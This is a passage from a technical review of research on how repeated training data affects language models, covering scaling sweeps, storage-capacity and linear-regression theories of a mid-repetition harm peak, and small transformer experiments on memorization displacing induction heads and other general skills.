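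This is reassuring about light repetition, but four copies are too few to test the 2022 finding. In the band that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, harm to general text becomes substantial at about 43 copies for an 800-million-parameter model. Sedova and colleagues' formula recommended 35 copies for Wikipedia, but even that many would reach the band only in models above about 1.2 billion parameters, and their largest model had 805 million. The advice on scarce domains is therefore consistent with the 2022 results at these sizes.

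### Are mid-sized models harmed most?

The table sets out the main comparisons. "Same kind of text" means new text from the corpus that the team repeated.

| Study | What stays fixed as models grow | Loss on | Which sizes suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Training tokens, repeated fraction and repeat count | General text | Middle sizes: 10 to 100 million parameters at 1,220 copies, near 1 billion at 122 |
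| Chudnovsky and colleagues | Tokens per parameter and repeated fraction, with each size at its worst repeat count | General text | Largest in wasted compute (33%, against 19% for the smallest), smallest in nats |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Tokens per parameter and the pool of documents | General text | Largest, which also repeat the pool most often |
| Jha and colleagues | Tokens per parameter and number of passes | Same kind of text | Larger models overfit after fewer passes |
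| Kim and colleagues, weight decay 0.1 | Unique tokens, with the best number of passes for each size | Same kind of text | Largest, which does worse than the next size down |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned weight decay | Unique tokens, with the best settings for each size | Same kind of text | No reversal: loss falls as models grow |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Unique tokens, number of passes and weight decay | Same kind of text | Largest |
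| Xu and colleagues | Unique tokens, with the best settings for each size | Same kind of text | Largest lose most from scarce text but still have the lowest loss |
| Sedova and colleagues | Training tokens and amount of target text | Repeated domain | Larger models overfit sooner but reach a lower loss |
| Li and colleagues, fixed tokens | Training tokens | Repeated domain | Larger models have a lower best repeat count |
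| Li and colleagues, fixed tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter and share of unique domain text | Repeated domain | Smaller models have a slightly lower best repeat count |

Mid-sized models are harmed more than smaller or larger ones when every model trains on the same number of copies and the range of sizes is wide enough. The number of copies that does the most harm falls as models grow, so a fixed number is too low to do the most harm to small models and too high to do the most harm to very large ones.

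A study has to cover a very wide range of model sizes for this to show. In the 2022 fit, the largest model in the harmful range at 1,220 copies is about 850 times the size of the smallest. The models in the 2026 rerun span only a factor of ten in size, those of Sedova and colleagues a factor of eight, and those of Xu and colleagues a factor of 19. Even the 2022 sweep was too narrow at 122 copies, because the worst-affected models were near its upper size limit and any recovery would have come at larger sizes.

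Most of the other designs could not have found that harm peaks at mid-sized models. If each model trains at the repetition count that harms it most, no model is below or past its worst point. If the number of passes stays low, harm still increases with repetition even in the largest models, and they look most vulnerable. If researchers choose the best settings for each size, they remove much of the harm they would need to compare.

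The evidence that mid-sized models suffer most at a fixed repeat count therefore still comes from the 2022 sweep, in which smaller models trained for much longer relative to their size. Researchers could check this result with matched training by giving every model 20 tokens per parameter, with 10% of those tokens coming from a pool of data repeated 500 times. The fit from Chudnovsky and colleagues puts the worst-affected size near 100 million parameters, so testing models from a few million to several billion parameters should show whether the damage declines on both sides of the peak.

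## Theories of the peak: incentives, storage capacity and linear regression

The 2022 sweep and the 2026 rerun both found that an intermediate repeat count does the most harm. A theory of this peak has to explain why memorizing a small pool makes a model worse at predicting everything else, and why the harm shrinks when the pool is smaller still. Hernandez and colleagues proposed an explanation based on incentives and storage capacity. Later measurements make it possible to check parts of it, and toy networks and linear regression suggest other ways a peak could arise.

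### The incentive to memorize

Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, and a repeated token counts as much towards that average as a new one. Hernandez and colleagues worked through an example with their rough figures of 2.0 nats per token for a model of 800 million parameters and 2.2 for one of 400 million. Suppose 10% of the larger model's training tokens come from the repeated pool. If it memorizes the pool completely, its loss there is 0. If memorizing also makes it predict all other text like a model half its size, its average training loss is

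0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below the 2.0 nats the model would have without memorizing. Training therefore favors memorization even when it halves the model's effective size.

The same reasoning works for any repeated fraction f. If L is the loss without memorizing and L′ is the loss on the rest of the text after memorizing, memorization pays as long as (1 − f)L′ is less than L, or

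L′ < L/(1 − f)

If L is 2.0 nats, the limit on L′ is 2.06 nats for a repeated fraction of 3%, 2.22 for 10% and 4.0 for 50%. For 90% the limit is 20 nats, which is too high to be informative, because even a model that guessed uniformly among 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

These limits are upper bounds on the damage from training, and the actual damage can be far smaller. With 10% repeats, the measured damage happens to be close to the limit, since it was roughly the halving in the example. With 50% repeats, the worst case was a tenfold cut in effective size, which corresponds to a rise in loss of perhaps 0.5 to 0.7 nats, while the limit would allow 2.0.

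The calculation also assumes that memorizing the pool raises the model's loss on the rest of the data. If it didn't, the average training loss would be 0.9 × 2.0, or 1.80 nats, and training would favor that outcome over 1.98. Something must prevent the model from reaching 1.80, and the incentive to memorize doesn't explain what it is.

The incentive to memorize also cannot produce a peak by itself. If repeated data makes up a fixed 10% of training, the reward for memorizing the whole pool is the same whether the pool appears 10 times or 10,000 times. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added the hypothesis that harm peaks when the pool is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. With a larger pool, the model also sees each document too few times to learn it.

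### Measuring how much a model can store

Testing this hypothesis requires an estimate of capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured it with random data. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

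The researchers measured memorization as the dataset's full size in bits minus the number of bits needed to write it down with the model's help. Memorization rose as they enlarged the dataset, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, and the headline estimate is 3.6.

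Morris and colleagues then trained on carefully deduplicated web text. Test loss got worse as the dataset's size in bits approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model without enough room to store each example separately has to use information that several examples share, and that this leads it to learn general patterns.

This is double descent, with the location of the peak measured. However, the model in these experiments trains on its whole dataset repeatedly, with no new text mixed in. If the same rule held for a repeated pool mixed with new text, an 800-million-parameter model would do worst with a pool of about 1 billion tokens. In the 2022 sweep, 10% of the training budget would cover such a pool only 10 times, whereas the worst repeat count was about 100.

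### Does the worst pool fill much of the model?

The two repetition studies did not compare the pools of repeated data that did the most harm with a measured storage capacity. The calculations below are a rough check of the hypothesis, not published results.

Memorizing a token takes about as many bits as the model's usual loss when predicting it, because that loss measures the information the model lacks. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, or 2.9 bits (one nat is 1.44 bits), the 100 million tokens in the worst pool for the 800-million-parameter model hold about 290 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 2.9 billion bits, so the pool fills about 10% of that capacity.

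In the 2026 rerun, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that a repeated pool of about 4.5 million tokens did the most harm to the largest model, which has 344 million parameters. At about 4.3 bits per token, that pool contains 19 million bits, equal to 1.6% of the model's capacity. Excluding the model's large embedding tables raises the share to about 3%.

Ten percent might count as a large fraction, but 1.6% or 3% hardly does. Lost storage capacity also explains little of the harm. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that removing 10% of the 800-million-parameter model's parameters would raise its loss by about 0.014 nats, compared with about 0.1 for the halving of its effective size caused by repetition. Removing 1.6% from the 344-million-parameter model would raise its loss by 0.003 nats, compared with about 0.08 from repetition.

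How the peak moves with model size provides another test. If harm always peaked when the pool filled the same share of the model, the most harmful pool size would grow in proportion to the number of parameters, N. The 2022 fit implies that it grows as roughly N^0.5, while the 2026 fit gives N^1.84.

The 2026 exponent depends heavily on how one counts parameters. Without the embedding tables, the change from the smallest model to the largest gives about N^1.3. The larger model also predicts text better and has less to store per token, so measuring the pool in bits as well lowers the exponent to about 1.1, which is close to proportional. Leaving out much of the tables is reasonable because a pool of 50,000 tokens can't use most of their 151,670 entries. Comparing model sizes therefore doesn't rule out a fixed share of capacity in the rerun, although that share would be only 2% or 3%.

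The effect of training length is harder to reconcile with the storage capacity hypothesis. A model doesn't gain parameters when it trains for longer, so the pool of repeated data that harms it most should stay about the same size. In the rerun, the most harmful number of repeats stayed nearly constant, so the most harmful pool grew with training length.

Capacity better predicts where the harm begins. In the 2022 sweep, the pool held 82 million tokens when it was repeated 122 times, and models started to fall behind their controls at around 100 million parameters. If the loss rises by 0.2 nats per token with each halving in size, a model of that size has a loss of about 2.6 nats per token. At that loss, the pool holds about 310 million bits, just under the model's estimated capacity of 360 million, so smaller models would not have had room for all of it.

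### Dividing capacity between the pool and new text

A model that trains mostly on new text already uses its capacity to store general patterns. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, developed a theory of how an ideal learner would divide limited capacity between web text and a small set of facts. The learner would use each bit of capacity where it lowers the average loss most.

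Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M^α. One more bit of capacity then lowers this loss by αA/M^(α+1), so each bit helps less than the one before. The value of a bit used to store a fact depends on how often the fact appears in training. An ideal learner stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The threshold is lower for larger models because they have already stored the more useful patterns in web text.

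Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies into web pages. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model memorized almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of training. The researchers then removed some biographies without raising their total share of training, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Accuracy rose to 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies, but was close to zero when they kept 62.5%.

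This abrupt change supports one side of the 2022 hypothesis. When a pool of data makes up a fixed share of training, a model can memorize almost none of it if the pool is slightly too large. Many repeats do not guarantee memorization either. A 70-million-parameter model had almost no accuracy on biographies that made up 20% of its training, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. However, the wording varied between appearances, so these were not exact copies.

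The measured threshold frequency fell as N^−1.15, close to the predicted N^−1.28. At a fixed repeated fraction, each document's frequency is inversely proportional to pool size, so the largest pool worth memorizing should grow slightly faster than the model, as about N^1.2 or N^1.3. This matches the 2026 trend when the embedding tables are excluded, but not the much slower growth in the 2022 sweep.

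The theory can also produce a peak in harm. A small pool of repeated documents takes little capacity to store, and in a very large pool each document appears too rarely to be worth storing. The harm should be greatest for the largest pool that is worth storing in full. A rough estimate of that pool's size assumes that a model with half its capacity left for new text predicts that text like a model half the size. With 10% repeats, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter and the refitted Chinchilla constants, the worst pool for an 800-million-parameter model would be about 550 million tokens. Storing it would fill 55% of the model's capacity, and the model would then perform like one 45% of its size.

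The predicted damage is close to the halving in the 2022 sweep, so competition for space could in principle do that much harm. But the calculation gives only 18 repeats of the pool, compared with a measured worst count of about 100. For the 344-million-parameter model, it gives 4 repeats, compared with a measured 155.

One reason for the mismatch may be that real models need more copies to memorize anything than an ideal learner, which stores whatever is worth storing, however little training it gets. Morris and colleagues came close to this ideal because they trained for so long. Their model with 6.9 million parameters would have gone about 57,000 times through a dataset just large enough to fill it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared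 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, the worst pool for the 800-million-parameter model would fill 36% of its capacity instead of 10%.

The other text in the mix can reduce storage much further. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of training with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. Models then stored up to 20 times less about the people who appeared 100 times. When the filler instead repeated biographies of just 1,000 people, storage did not fall. This fits the finding that a tiny pool repeated very often does little harm, although the experiment measured stored facts rather than test loss.

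A 20-fold reduction cannot have applied to the 2022 models. It would have made the worst pool about seven times too large to store, but the loss on that pool approached zero near the peak. Still, the experiment shows that how much a model can store depends on how often it trains on the material and on what else it trains on, so no single number of bits per parameter can settle the capacity question.

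### Storing examples in place of features

Memorization could also do harm by changing what a network represents. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied this in networks small enough to draw. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, of which only about 10 were not zero. The network had to compress the list into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

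h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the compressed pair, W and b are the parameters the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A pair of numbers is a point on a plane, so the researchers could plot where the network placed each training example and each feature.

When there were few training examples, they formed a regular polygon on the plane, spaced so that the network could tell them apart, while the features formed no clear pattern. With many examples, the network placed five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. It had changed from storing data points to storing features that occur in many data points, including new ones. Between these two cases, the arrangement was messy and the average test loss had a bump.

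The data contained no wrong labels, so double descent can occur without them. The bump grew when the researchers trained for longer or used less weight decay, and it disappeared at a weight decay of 1.0. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same regimes, but the transition covered a wider range of dataset sizes and the test loss reached about 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the difference. The existence of the transition is therefore better established than its location or severity.

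Jermyn also tested repeated data, in a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues. One example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000 examples, which is large enough for the network to learn features. The network stored that example in one of the five places in the pentagon, where it replaced a feature. When more than five examples were repeated, five of them filled the pentagon and the network stored no general features.

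A rough estimate shows when this should happen. Let T be the number of training examples, N the number of features, and q the probability that a feature is active in an example. Learning one feature helps with about Tq examples. An example has about Nq active features, so memorizing it helps with RNq feature values if it appears R times. Memorizing is the better use of a place when RNq is greater than Tq, which means

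R > T/N

The boundary Jermyn measured was close to 0.4 × T/N in the larger datasets, but in the smaller ones, networks needed more repeats than estimated.

This toy model directly shows memorization displacing general knowledge, which the large training sweeps could not do. It also suggests how the harm could peak at an intermediate repeat count. At a fixed repeated fraction, more copies mean fewer distinct repeated examples. Below the threshold, the network would memorize none of them, and at very high repeat counts there would be too few to fill all five places. Jermyn did not test this. The estimate implies that the threshold rises with the amount of training data, but the worst repeat count in the 2026 rerun hardly changed with training length.

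In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a more general account of displacement. They trained networks on 32 regression tasks that shared one layer. In their theory, a feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much of the variation in the correct answer it explains. A layer with room for 100 features keeps the 100 with the highest utility. If this applies to repeated data, repetition would raise the utility of details that matter only for the repeated pool, and these could push out general features near the bottom of the ranking.

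Displacement can also happen repeatedly during training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then reintroduced it briefly. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time but lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed, while wider networks retained what they had learned and added to it. This interference could make memorization more harmful than an estimate based on storage alone, because text that takes up little space might still disrupt what the model learns from other text.

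The researchers found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned rare, complex tasks inserted into the training text, and in these larger models, training on one task interfered less with another. None of these experiments used a repeated pool. If interference were the main cause of the harm, larger models should suffer less. The 2026 results fit this prediction when harm is measured in nats, but not when it is measured in wasted compute.

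### A peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues studied a linear regression in which each example is a list of independent random numbers and its label is a weighted sum of all of them. The learner gets only the first m numbers and estimates their weights by least squares. Its training data contain n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each.

Let z be the part of a label that comes from the numbers hidden from the learner. There is no noise in the labels, but z acts like noise because the learner has no information about it. In a finite dataset, z is correlated by chance with the visible numbers, and least squares mistakes some of this correlation for a real pattern. The resulting error in the weights is

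a = B⁻¹ × (the sum of xz over all training rows)

where x is the list of visible numbers and B is the sum of xxᵀ over the same rows. If C_u is this second sum for the unique examples and C_d is the sum for one copy of each repeated example, B = C_u + rC_d.

Copies do more harm than new examples because they all share one value of z. For r different examples, the values of z vary and partly cancel, so the variance of their combined contribution grows in proportion to r. For r copies, nothing cancels. Their contribution is r times as large as that of one copy, so its variance is r² times as large. The variance of the sum of xz is therefore σ²(C_u + r²C_d), where σ² is the variance of z. Test inputs are independent with variance 1, so the expected test error is

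σ² × [1 + tr(B⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)B⁻¹)]

The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 is the error no learner could avoid without knowing the hidden numbers, and the second term is the extra error from misjudging the weights. Chudnovsky and colleagues confirmed the formula with simulations, in which the extra error also peaked at intermediate settings.

An approximation, which is not in their paper, makes the reason for the peak easier to see. Suppose n is much larger than m, and d is much smaller than m. The unique examples then contribute about n to B in every direction. Each repeated example contributes a further rm or so in its own direction, because the squared length of x is about m. In units of σ², the pool adds an error of about

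d(n + r²m)/(n + rm)²

The remaining m − d directions add about 1/n each. The table shows this for 100 visible numbers and 9,000 unique examples, with repeats making up about 10% of the training data.

| Copies (r) | Repeated examples (d) | Error from the pool | Total extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 90 | 11 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.019 |

With 10,000 unique examples and no repeats, the total would be about 0.010. The approximation is least accurate in the first row, where 50 examples in 100 dimensions overlap considerably. Correcting for this lowers the error due to the pool to about 0.018 but does not change the pattern.

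The peak comes from two opposing effects. With few copies, the unique examples outweigh each repeated one, so the learner fits little of its z. As copies increase, the learner fits more of it, and the harm from each repeated example rises to a maximum of about 1/m. But at a fixed repeated fraction, more copies also mean fewer distinct repeated examples. The two effects balance at about r = n/m, which is 90 copies here, when the learner has fitted about half of each repeated example's z.

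Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that their formulas depend only weakly on n, and they connect this with the finding that training length hardly changed the worst repeat count in language models. In the approximation, the size of the worst pool is indeed about m × f/(1 − f), or 11 examples, whatever the value of n. But the worst repeat count is proportional to n, and would be about 180 with 18,000 unique examples and the same repeated fraction. In the language models, the worst repeat count stayed nearly constant, so the size of the worst pool grew with training length.

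The regression also fails to match the trend with model size in the rerun. If the number of visible numbers stands for model size and training data grow in proportion to it, n/m stays constant. The worst repeat count should then be the same for every model, yet it fell as models grew. These are the same predictions that follow from a pool filling a fixed share of capacity, and they fail for the same reasons. (The worst pool in the regression has one example for every nine weights, which resembles the 10% of capacity in the 2022 sweep, but the much smaller share in the 2026 rerun suggests a coincidence.)

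The regression therefore does a poor job of explaining where the peak falls in language models. It is more useful as a warning against treating a peak alone as evidence that memorization competes with induction heads or any other circuit. Repetition harms this learner because the same 100 weights have to fit both the repeated examples and everything else.

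## Small controlled experiments: does memorizing displace generalizing?

Test loss can rise even in a linear regression, so a rise alone does not show whether memorization has displaced a general skill. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks allow a more direct check. Researchers can design a task that can be solved either by memorizing the training data or by a method that also works on new data, then measure which solution the network uses as training goes on.

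### Memorizing a set of rules

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict each next state of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The researchers drew a fixed number of tables at random and generated new sequences from them throughout training.

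One way to do this, which works for any chain, is to count what followed the current state earlier in the same sequence. An induction head can do the counting. Alternatively, the network can store the tables in its parameters, work out which chain produced the sequence and look up the answer. A stored table gives better predictions than counts from a limited sequence, but it is useless for a chain the network was not trained on.

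Both strategies need the later attention layer but use it differently. An induction head attends narrowly, whereas the memorizing circuit attends broadly and averages the results into one vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues inserted this vector from one chain's sequence into the network's processing of another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the first chain's table. A network that switches from generalizing to memorizing therefore loses its induction head, which is the kind of displacement Hernandez and colleagues proposed.

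The outcome depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the network memorized them and never formed an induction head. With 94 to roughly 7,000, it formed one and predicted new chains well, but switched to memorizing as training continued. With more than 7,000, it should keep generalizing no matter how long it trains.

The lower threshold depends on speed. An induction head takes the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's output as a weighted average,

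prediction = θ × a + (1 − θ) × b

where a and b are the predictions of the two circuits and θ is a weight that training adjusts. Training shifts the weight towards the circuit that currently predicts better. The same weight multiplies the updates that each circuit receives, so an early lead grows and the slower circuit hardly develops, even if it would have been better in the end.

Two interventions support this account. Slowing the learning of the attention pattern that induction heads depend on roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain raised the threshold tenfold. At the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the network either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps.

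The upper threshold is an extrapolation. The time between generalizing and memorizing grew faster and faster as the number of chains increased, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorized, gives about 5,000. The threshold probably depends on capacity, since removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into predictions cut the limit tenfold in a simplified version of the memorizing circuit.

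A small set of chains resembles a small pool of repeated data, since each member gets a larger share of the training. But the toy network trains only on its fixed set of chains, so losing the induction head doesn't raise its training loss. In the 2022 runs with 10% repeats, nine-tenths of the tokens were new, and a model without induction heads would have predicted all of that new text less well. Induction heads are therefore much less likely to be completely replaced there than in the toy network. The memorized material also differs, because the toy network can memorize a chain without seeing any sequence of states twice.

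### Model size and the speed of memorizing

Song and Ye (2026) studied grokking in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* Grokking is when a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. They trained small transformers of many sizes to divide modulo a prime number. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained the models on half of all possible pairs of numbers and tested them on the other half.

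For each size, Song and Ye measured two learning times. The generalization time is the number of passes through the training data until the network gets 99% of the held-out answers right. The memorization time is the number of passes it needs to fit random answers containing the same amount of information, which it can only do by storing them.

Among networks large enough to learn the task, the smaller ones generalized without delay, while the larger ones memorized first. This change occurred near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, although the observed sizes were typically about a third smaller. Storage capacity alone could not predict the change, because some networks with more than enough room to store every answer still generalized immediately.

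Larger networks memorized faster. In one fit, memorization took about 37 passes through the data if the answers would fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. The time needed to generalize also fell with size, but less steeply at first.

The fitted curves cross again at much larger sizes, because memorization time levels off at a few passes while generalization time keeps falling. With the published constants and a prime of 113, memorization would come first only between about 240,000 and 5 million parameters, which would itself be a mid-size effect. However, Song and Ye tested only the lower limit statistically, and the upper limit requires extending the curve to networks that generalize in fewer than four passes.

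More data narrows this range. According to the curves, the range should disappear for primes above about 168, so that no network reliably memorizes first. Song and Ye still found a few networks that memorized first at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. As with the Markov chains, networks take longer to memorize a sufficiently varied dataset than to generalize from it.

Memorization delays generalization in the division task but does not replace it, whereas in the Markov chains it eventually does. A likely reason is that memorizing reaches a lower final loss than generalizing only in the Markov chains, where a stored table predicts better than counting. Division has exact answers, so the rule fits the training data as well as a stored list does. Repeated documents are more like the chains, since no general knowledge of English predicts a passage as well as having memorized it.

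In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) report a sharper contrast between model sizes. They trained four transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest, with about 1,500 parameters, solved all four in each of ten attempts. Models with about 5,000, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters never did, although they got everything else right. But on a list of 50 capital cities, the smallest model had 8.2% accuracy and the others had 100%.

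These results agree with Song and Ye's finding that small networks generalize directly, but four held-out problems are too few to support a strong conclusion. The smallest model also got no additions and under 5% of subtractions right on numbers up to 19, so it had not learned arithmetic in general. The largest model used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others, and Barron and White's control experiment equalized only weight decay and dropout, not the learning rate.

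They also trained each model on arithmetic and capitals together, and none solved the held-out problems. Only the smallest model had solved such problems when trained on arithmetic alone, and with the capitals added it got just 31% of additions and 39% of subtractions right. The extra facts may have exceeded its capacity. This is some evidence that facts and rules compete for capacity in a tiny model, but it isn't evidence that memorizing the facts made the larger models worse at generalizing.

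### Two strategies that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third to label. One of the first two images always belonged to the same class as the third. Each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training.

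The network could find the matching image and copy its label, or it could recall the class's label from training and look for it in the input. To tell these apart, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that copying would give the swapped label and memory would give the original. Copying appeared first, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and then memory took over. By that point, the network had been asked to label an image from each class about 1,600 times on average.

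The heads in the later layer hardly changed during this takeover. When Singh and colleagues replaced that layer at earlier checkpoints with its final version, the network behaved almost as before. When they froze the earlier layer, the change of strategy stopped. Heads in the earlier layer had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, so the later layer received different information and its induction heads became part of the memory strategy.

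Prefix matching scores could fall in the same way in a language model trained on repeated data, even if the induction head's own parameters did not change. The fault would be in an earlier layer, and researchers could easily miss it if they measured only each head's direct contribution to the output. Hernandez and colleagues used this kind of measurement on their two-layer model and found no clear cause for its errors.

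Sharing parts also explains how copying could form so quickly. When Singh and colleagues randomized the labels between inputs, copying became the only useful strategy, and the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the later layer from a network that relied on memory. This worked even with a layer from a network that had never learned to copy, as long as the layer came from the middle of training. With a layer taken after the memory strategy had fully formed, copying did not appear at all.

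Singh and colleagues summarize the relationship in a simple loss function:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

The letters a to d are vectors to learn, stars mark their correct values, and products such as abc are tensor products, which multiply every combination of entries. Copying uses a, b and c, while memory uses d, b and c, so learning b and c helps both. The last term penalizes having a and d together. The constant μ is a disadvantage that copying has even when learned perfectly. If μ is positive, copying forms first because a is shorter than d and quicker to learn, and then a shrinks back to zero as d develops.

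If μ is zero, copying should persist. The researchers tested this in the transformer by making the matching image identical to the one the network had to label, instead of another example of the same character. Copying then remained the main strategy, and it also persisted in a larger, 12-layer model. Memory had displaced copying in the original task because memory gave a lower loss there, not because the network generally tends to replace copying with memory after long training.

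### Repetition within one input

Repetition within a single input rewards copying, whereas repetition across training rewards memorizing.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) varied the first kind. They trained two-layer models of 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and changed the share of inputs in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurred twice. When more inputs had a repeated pair, the induction heads were stronger but did not form earlier. No induction heads formed when only 30% of inputs had a repeated pair, or when inputs were 16 tokens or shorter.

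A further 60 models, trained on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of English, gave a more exact boundary. Frequency here is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same input, followed by some other token. Reliability is the chance that the same token follows again. The fitted boundary was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Even rare repetition can be enough for a clear induction head to form if the same continuation follows reliably enough. If 10% of tokens are such recurrences, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time. If only 1% are, it has to follow 89% of the time.

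Zucchet and colleagues compared repetition within an input and repetition across training, using one task. The network received pairs of symbols, followed by one symbol from a pair, and had to produce the other. Repeating the relevant pair within the input made the skill appear up to four times sooner. Asking about two of the symbols more often across training made it appear up to twice as soon, even on test data without repetition.

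These speedups have different causes. Repeating a pair within the input gives the network more places to find the answer, so even unfocused attention picks up a useful signal. When a few symbols recur across training, the network first learns how to handle those symbols. This makes attending to the right place useful, and the improved attention then helps the network learn the other symbols. Too much of either kind of repetition led to shortcuts that failed on the test data. For example, if the relevant pair occurs several times, the network can pick the most common partner without checking which symbol the question is about.

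Repetition within inputs also helps language models trained on real text. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) studied models of about 340 million parameters that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. These models are poor at reproducing details from far back in a text. Ordinary training gives them little practice at this, since only 1.7% of sampled tokens completed a rare pair that had occurred earlier in the same input. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the inputs and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. Together, these changes closed the gap with an ordinary transformer on rare pairs from at least 512 tokens back, but made general prediction slightly worse.

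These results don't conflict with the 2022 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeated data damaged models' ability to copy text. They repeated a random sample of whole documents, which left the amount of repetition within each document about the same. The repeated documents therefore encouraged memorization without giving the models more training in copying.

### Repeated examples that speed up learning

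A more direct challenge comes from arithmetic. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers of 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, then counted how many divisors from 1 to 100 the models could recognize. After a billion training examples, models trained on 25 million distinct examples, repeated about 42 times, recognized 62 divisors, compared with 27 for models trained only on new examples.

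Another of their experiments closely resembles the 2022 design. A quarter of the training data came from a random set of 50,000 examples, each repeated about 3,000 times, and the rest was new examples. These models recognized 67 divisors, compared with 25 for models trained only on new examples. Based on the 2022 fit, 3,000 copies would be well inside the harmful range for a language model of this size.

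For multiplication modulo 67, none of the 30 models trained only on new examples learned the task, while 58% of those that also trained on a repeated set reached 99% accuracy. Carefully chosen repeated sets did little or no better than random ones. Repetition helped only when each batch, the group of examples that the model processes before an update, mixed repeated and new examples. But models trained on only a million distinct examples in total overfitted and recognized just 21 divisors.

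Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Less Data, Faster Training*. In one of their tasks, a network receives 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must learn to output the product of six of them without being told which six. A network trained on 16,384 examples learned this in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs took more than 2,000. Both networks saw every example in their dataset once per step, so the small dataset itself must have helped.

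They attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make the network's output layer grow faster. The larger output layer then passes stronger updates to the earlier layer, which has to learn which inputs matter. Small datasets with random labels gave a similar speedup, although they contain nothing useful to memorize. Adjusting the starting size or learning rate of each layer removed much of the difference. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from a better balance between layers, which developers could achieve without repeating data.

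This helps explain why the same kind of repetition can help with arithmetic and harm language models. On these tasks, a network trained on new examples can go a very long time without improving, so anything that helps it start learning is valuable. Language models, by contrast, improve steadily on new text. Their induction heads do appear suddenly, but in Olsson and colleagues' models this happened within the first 5 billion tokens. In a run of 100 billion tokens, forming them twice as fast would shorten training by only a few percent.

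Repetition can also help in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on long written solutions to mathematical problems averaged 10.6% accuracy after one pass over 6,400 solutions and 22.1% after four passes over 1,600. The gains leveled off at around 32 to 64 passes. The model had already learned language and some mathematics, so the result concerns how well repetition teaches it to use those skills. It is not evidence that repeating text during pretraining does no harm.

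### Capacity, speed or a lower loss?

Memorization could displace a general skill by using up shared capacity, by forming first, or by offering a lower loss. The experiments in which memorizing and generalizing can be told apart most strongly support the third explanation. A lower loss explains why networks abandon a general strategy that already works, and when Singh and colleagues removed the advantage of memorizing in their task, the networks kept copying.

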